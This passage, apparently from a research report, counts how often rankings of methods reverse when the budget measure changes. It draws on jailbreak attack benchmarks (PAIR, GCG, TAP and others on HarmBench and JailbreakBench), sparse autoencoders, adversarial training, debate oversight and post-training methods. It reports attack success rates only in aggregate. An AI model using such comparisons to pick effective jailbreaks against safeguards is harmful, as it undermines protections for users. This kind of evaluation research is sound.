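Ehghaghi and colleagues published intervals for three attacks on nine models. Their measures include attack success at ten queries and the average compute an attack needs to reach 50% success. The table applies the counting rule to those two measures. Each cell gives the number of models on which a pair of attacks reversed order, kept the same winner or was unresolved.

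| Pair of attacks | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR and JailBroken | 3 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| PAIR and GCG | 0 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 3 |
| JailBroken and GCG | 0 / 7 / 2 | 0 / 7 / 2 |
| All pairs | 3 / 16 / 8 | 1 / 16 / 10 |

On HarmBench, the ranking reverses for three models: Tulu 3 DPO, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. PAIR led on all three at ten queries but needed more compute. On JailbreakBench, Qwen3 4B is the only model for which the intervals do not overlap.

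The reversal rate depends heavily on which pairs of methods are counted. On HarmBench, the ranking of PAIR and JailBroken reverses on half of the models with a clear result, while the rate for all three pairs together is 16%. GCG lowers the combined rate because it did worse on both measures wherever the difference was clear.

These reversals also don't isolate the effect of changing the resource, because the point at which the attacks are compared changes too. One measure is the success rate after ten queries, and the other is the FLOPs each attack had used when it reached 50% success.

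If JailBroken reached 50% success in fewer queries than PAIR and PAIR overtook it later, JailBroken would win at 50% in both queries and FLOPs, and the reversal would come entirely from the change of threshold. If PAIR reached 50% in fewer queries but used more compute, the reversal would come from the change of resource. The published tables don't give the number of queries at 50%, so they don't show which explanation is right. A cleaner test would rank the methods by queries and then by FLOPs needed to reach 50%, or by success at equal queries and then at equal FLOPs.

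The same study allows a small count of ranking reversals for defences, using only compute as the resource. The safety ranking of Qwen3 4B and SafeRL reverses as compute changes under PAIR, but not under the other two attacks. SafeRL is safer at every compute level under JailBroken and less safe at every level under GCG.

### Attacks under different caps on calls

He et al. report average success rates for eight attacks at six caps on the number of calls to the target model. The eight attacks form 28 pairs of attacks, and the next table compares the order within these pairs at each smaller cap with the order at 100 calls.

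| Smaller cap | Reversed | Exact tie | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 calls | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 calls | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| 30 calls | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 50 calls | 0 | 1 | 27 |

A quarter of the 28 pairs reverse between caps of 1 and 100, but none reverse between 50 and 100. Across all six caps, 10 pairs change order at least once. A reported reversal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how far apart the budgets were.

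These averages have no published intervals, so some of the reversals may be noise. If any gap under five percentage points counts as a tie, 16 pairs have a clear winner at both 1 and 100 calls. Only two of those pairs reverse, and both involve TAP, which leads BoN and Rainbow Teaming at one call but trails them at 100. The five-point margin is arbitrary and probably too strict at one call, where several attacks succeed less than 10% of the time and small gaps can be real.

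The target-call and helper-call figures from He's group do isolate the resource, because the threshold stays at 60% success while the unit changes.

Six attacks reached 60% success against Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 15 pairs, 7 reverse when the attacks are ranked by helper calls instead of target calls. If differences under 5% count as ties, 5 pairs reverse, 7 keep the same winner and 3 are unresolved. One of the five reversals, ReNeLLM against TAP, barely exceeds that margin. Against Llama 3.1 70B, with a different helper model and different requests, 3 pairs reverse, 10 keep the same winner and 2 are unresolved.

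These fairly high rates make sense, because an attack can use a helper to improve its prompts before trying them on the target, so an attack that makes fewer calls to one often makes more to the other. Rankings should reverse less often when the two resources rise together, as FLOPs and training time do on the same hardware.

### Cases from interpretability, training and oversight

Few studies of other safety methods publish tables complete enough to count reversals. The next table instead lists individual comparisons, including those in which the ranking did not reverse. The first seven rows cover interpretability, the next four adversarial training, and the last five oversight.

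| Study | Methods | Winner under the first match | Winner under the second match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues | Switch SAE, TopK SAE | Equal FLOPs: Switch | Equal width: TopK | Reversed |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Crosscoder, one SAE per layer | Equal features: crosscoder | Equal compute: SAEs | Reversed |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | Equal features: cross-layer | Equal compute: cross-layer on some metrics, level on others | Same winner |
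| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated SAE, standard SAE | Equal compute: Gated | Equal width: Gated, by inference | Same winner |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | JumpReLU, TopK | L0 of 32: JumpReLU | L0 of 64: TopK | Unresolved; gaps within the variation between runs |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | KronSAE, TopK | Equal width: about level | Equal encoder compute: no clear winner | Unresolved |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Matryoshka, ReLU SAE, on sparse probing | Usual L0: Matryoshka | L0 above 200: ReLU | Unresolved; noisy test |
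| Wong and colleagues | Single-step, seven-step training | Ten minutes: single-step | One hour: probably seven-step | Unresolved; no hour-long single-step run |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | APART, ATTA-10 | Small network: APART | Large network: ATTA-10 | Unresolved; first gap only 0.3 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Large network, small network | Equal data: large | Equal compute: small | Unresolved; predicted by a fitted law |
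| Wang, Pang and colleagues | IDBH, ordinary cropping and flipping | No extra images: IDBH | A million generated images: level | Unresolved |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | Three rounds: debate | One round: debate | Same winner |
| Elasky and colleagues | Debate, consultancy, on one programming pairing | One consultant: debate | Two consultants: debate | Same winner |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Swiss InfoGain, Borda-Copeland | Most budgets under 15,000 labels: Swiss InfoGain | More than 15,000 labels: Borda-Copeland | Reversed |
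| Singhi and colleagues | Verifier, majority voting | Equal solutions: verifier | Equal compute, small budgets: voting | Reversed |
| Nguyen, Gupta and Le | Multi-agent debate, majority voting | 1,200 tokens: voting | 6,000 tokens: about level | Unresolved |

Four comparisons reversed, four kept the same winner and eight are unresolved. In three of the four reversals, those involving Switch SAEs, crosscoders and verifiers, one method uses many times as much compute per feature or per solution as the other. A large difference doesn't guarantee a reversal, since cross-layer transcoders also use several times as much compute per feature as per-layer ones but remained competitive at equal compute.

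None of the four adversarial training cases has a clear result. In two, a difference was too small to show whether the ranking reverses, and in the other two, nobody trained the networks needed to find out. More runs at a second budget would help more than new methods would.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Half of the resolved cases in the table reversed. The share among all comparisons is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to publish results for a second budget when it changes the ranking.

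Selective publication can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose there are 200 comparisons, and 20 of them would reverse at a second budget. Researchers publish results at the second budget for 12 of those 20, because the reversal changes their advice, but for only 18 of the other 180. A reader would find 30 comparisons with two budgets, see that 12 of them reversed, and estimate a reversal rate of 40%, when the true rate is 10%.

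The same pattern appears in ordinary language-model training. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares instruction tuning with reasoning distillation, which trains a model on another model's worked reasoning. Distillation did better at equal parameter counts, but instruction tuning did better at equal training FLOPs for every model size tested. Its lead shrank as the models grew. The paper reports both comparisons because the ranking reverses, which makes the equal-parameter result misleading.

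There is also a bias in the other direction, because a team whose new method wins at equal width but loses at equal compute has a reason to publish only the first comparison. Nobody knows how many such results are missing, so the table can't show whether the true reversal rate is above or below one half.

The pairs in a full table aren't independent either. Eight attacks make 28 pairs but only eight budget curves, so one attack that climbs the ranking can reverse several pairs at once. Between 1 and 100 calls, five of the seven reversals in He's averages involve Rainbow Teaming or GPTFuzzer. Among the other six attacks, two of the 15 pairs reverse. Models and benchmarks also overlap. Four of Ehghaghi's nine models are versions of Tulu 3 8B, and JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench.

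Ordinary confidence intervals ignore this overlap. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) counts how often two methods change places when the set of candidate gene links changes. It finds 22 reversals in 135 pairs (16.3%), with an interval of 11.0% to 23.4%, the same as a standard formula gives for 135 independent trials. But 6 of 15 pairs reversed in one set of immune-tissue tests and none of 15 in one set of kidney tests, which suggests that reversals cluster and that the true uncertainty is larger.

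### Counts from outside safety

Some studies in neighbouring fields run every method on a planned grid of budgets, which avoids much of the selection problem. Their reversal rates can't be carried over to safety methods, but they give a sense of the possible range.

Liu and Han timed six methods that examine a whole image dataset before choosing which images to train on. They compared each method with a random subset of the same size, using three datasets and three subset sizes, for a total of 54 comparisons. The selection method took longer in all 54 and scored lower than the random subset in 34. In those 34, giving random choice the same amount of time would be very unlikely to change the winner. That leaves at most 20 comparisons (37%) that might reverse, or nine (17%) if only gains of more than one percentage point count as wins.

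At least two of the larger gains seem to reverse once selection time is counted. Herding led with a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, but Liu and Han estimate that random choice would match it with about 14% of the images, and that the time Herding spent on selection would be enough to train on 30%. On a dataset of bird photographs, Herding led by two points with 30% of the images. Random choice needed about 4% more of the dataset to catch up, and the time Herding spent on selection was enough to train on 32% more.

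No selection method won at any of the 16 equal-time budgets, and this result is fairly stable. When Liu and Han resampled the random seeds in every possible way, a selection method won 12 of 216 decisions on CIFAR-10 and none of 216 on Tiny ImageNet. However, the 16 budgets share many training runs, so they amount to fewer than 16 independent tests.

Language models can also change places when they have more room to answer. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question on three benchmarks. The top model changed on all three:

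| Benchmark | Leader with fewer tokens | Leader with 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% at 256 tokens | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% at 1,024 tokens | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% at 512 tokens | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

By the counting rule, rankings reversed on two of the three benchmarks, GSM8K and GPQA, and the result on MATH-500 is unresolved. The change on GSM8K is clear. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B finished 3.7 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). On GPQA, GPT-OSS 20B finished only one point ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. The better evidence of a reversal there is that the small Llama model led the large one at 512 tokens but trailed it at 1,024.

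Much of this reversal comes from unfinished answers, which the study marks as wrong. A model that writes long answers therefore loses on small token budgets even if it reasons well. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led overall, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the questions that all four models had finished. For a user with a hard token limit, the overall score is the right one. The count also includes only changes in which model leads. Four models make six pairs, and the leader can change while most of those pairs keep their order.

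The highest rate comes from a study of model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with several methods that developers use to align models with human preferences, and scored them on school mathematics. Five methods have results at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
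| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between the smaller models and the 7-billion-parameter ones, and only IPO and KTO keep theirs. A few of these reversals are uncertain. For example, KTO and DPO were two points apart at the smaller size, and KTO's score varied by almost that much between runs. Li also trained the two sizes differently, updating every parameter in the smaller models but only a small set of added parameters in the larger ones. This is unlikely to explain the reversals, because both ways of training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, but nobody tested full training at 7 billion. Part of the change comes from formatting. At the larger size, SimPO's answers followed the expected format unusually well, while SFT lost 3.9 points because some of its answers did not.

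Four of the methods, SFT, KTO, DPO and SimPO, have results at both 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and none of their six pairs changes order between those sizes. The study's reversal rate is therefore 0% when the larger model has 3 billion parameters and 90% when it has 7 billion.
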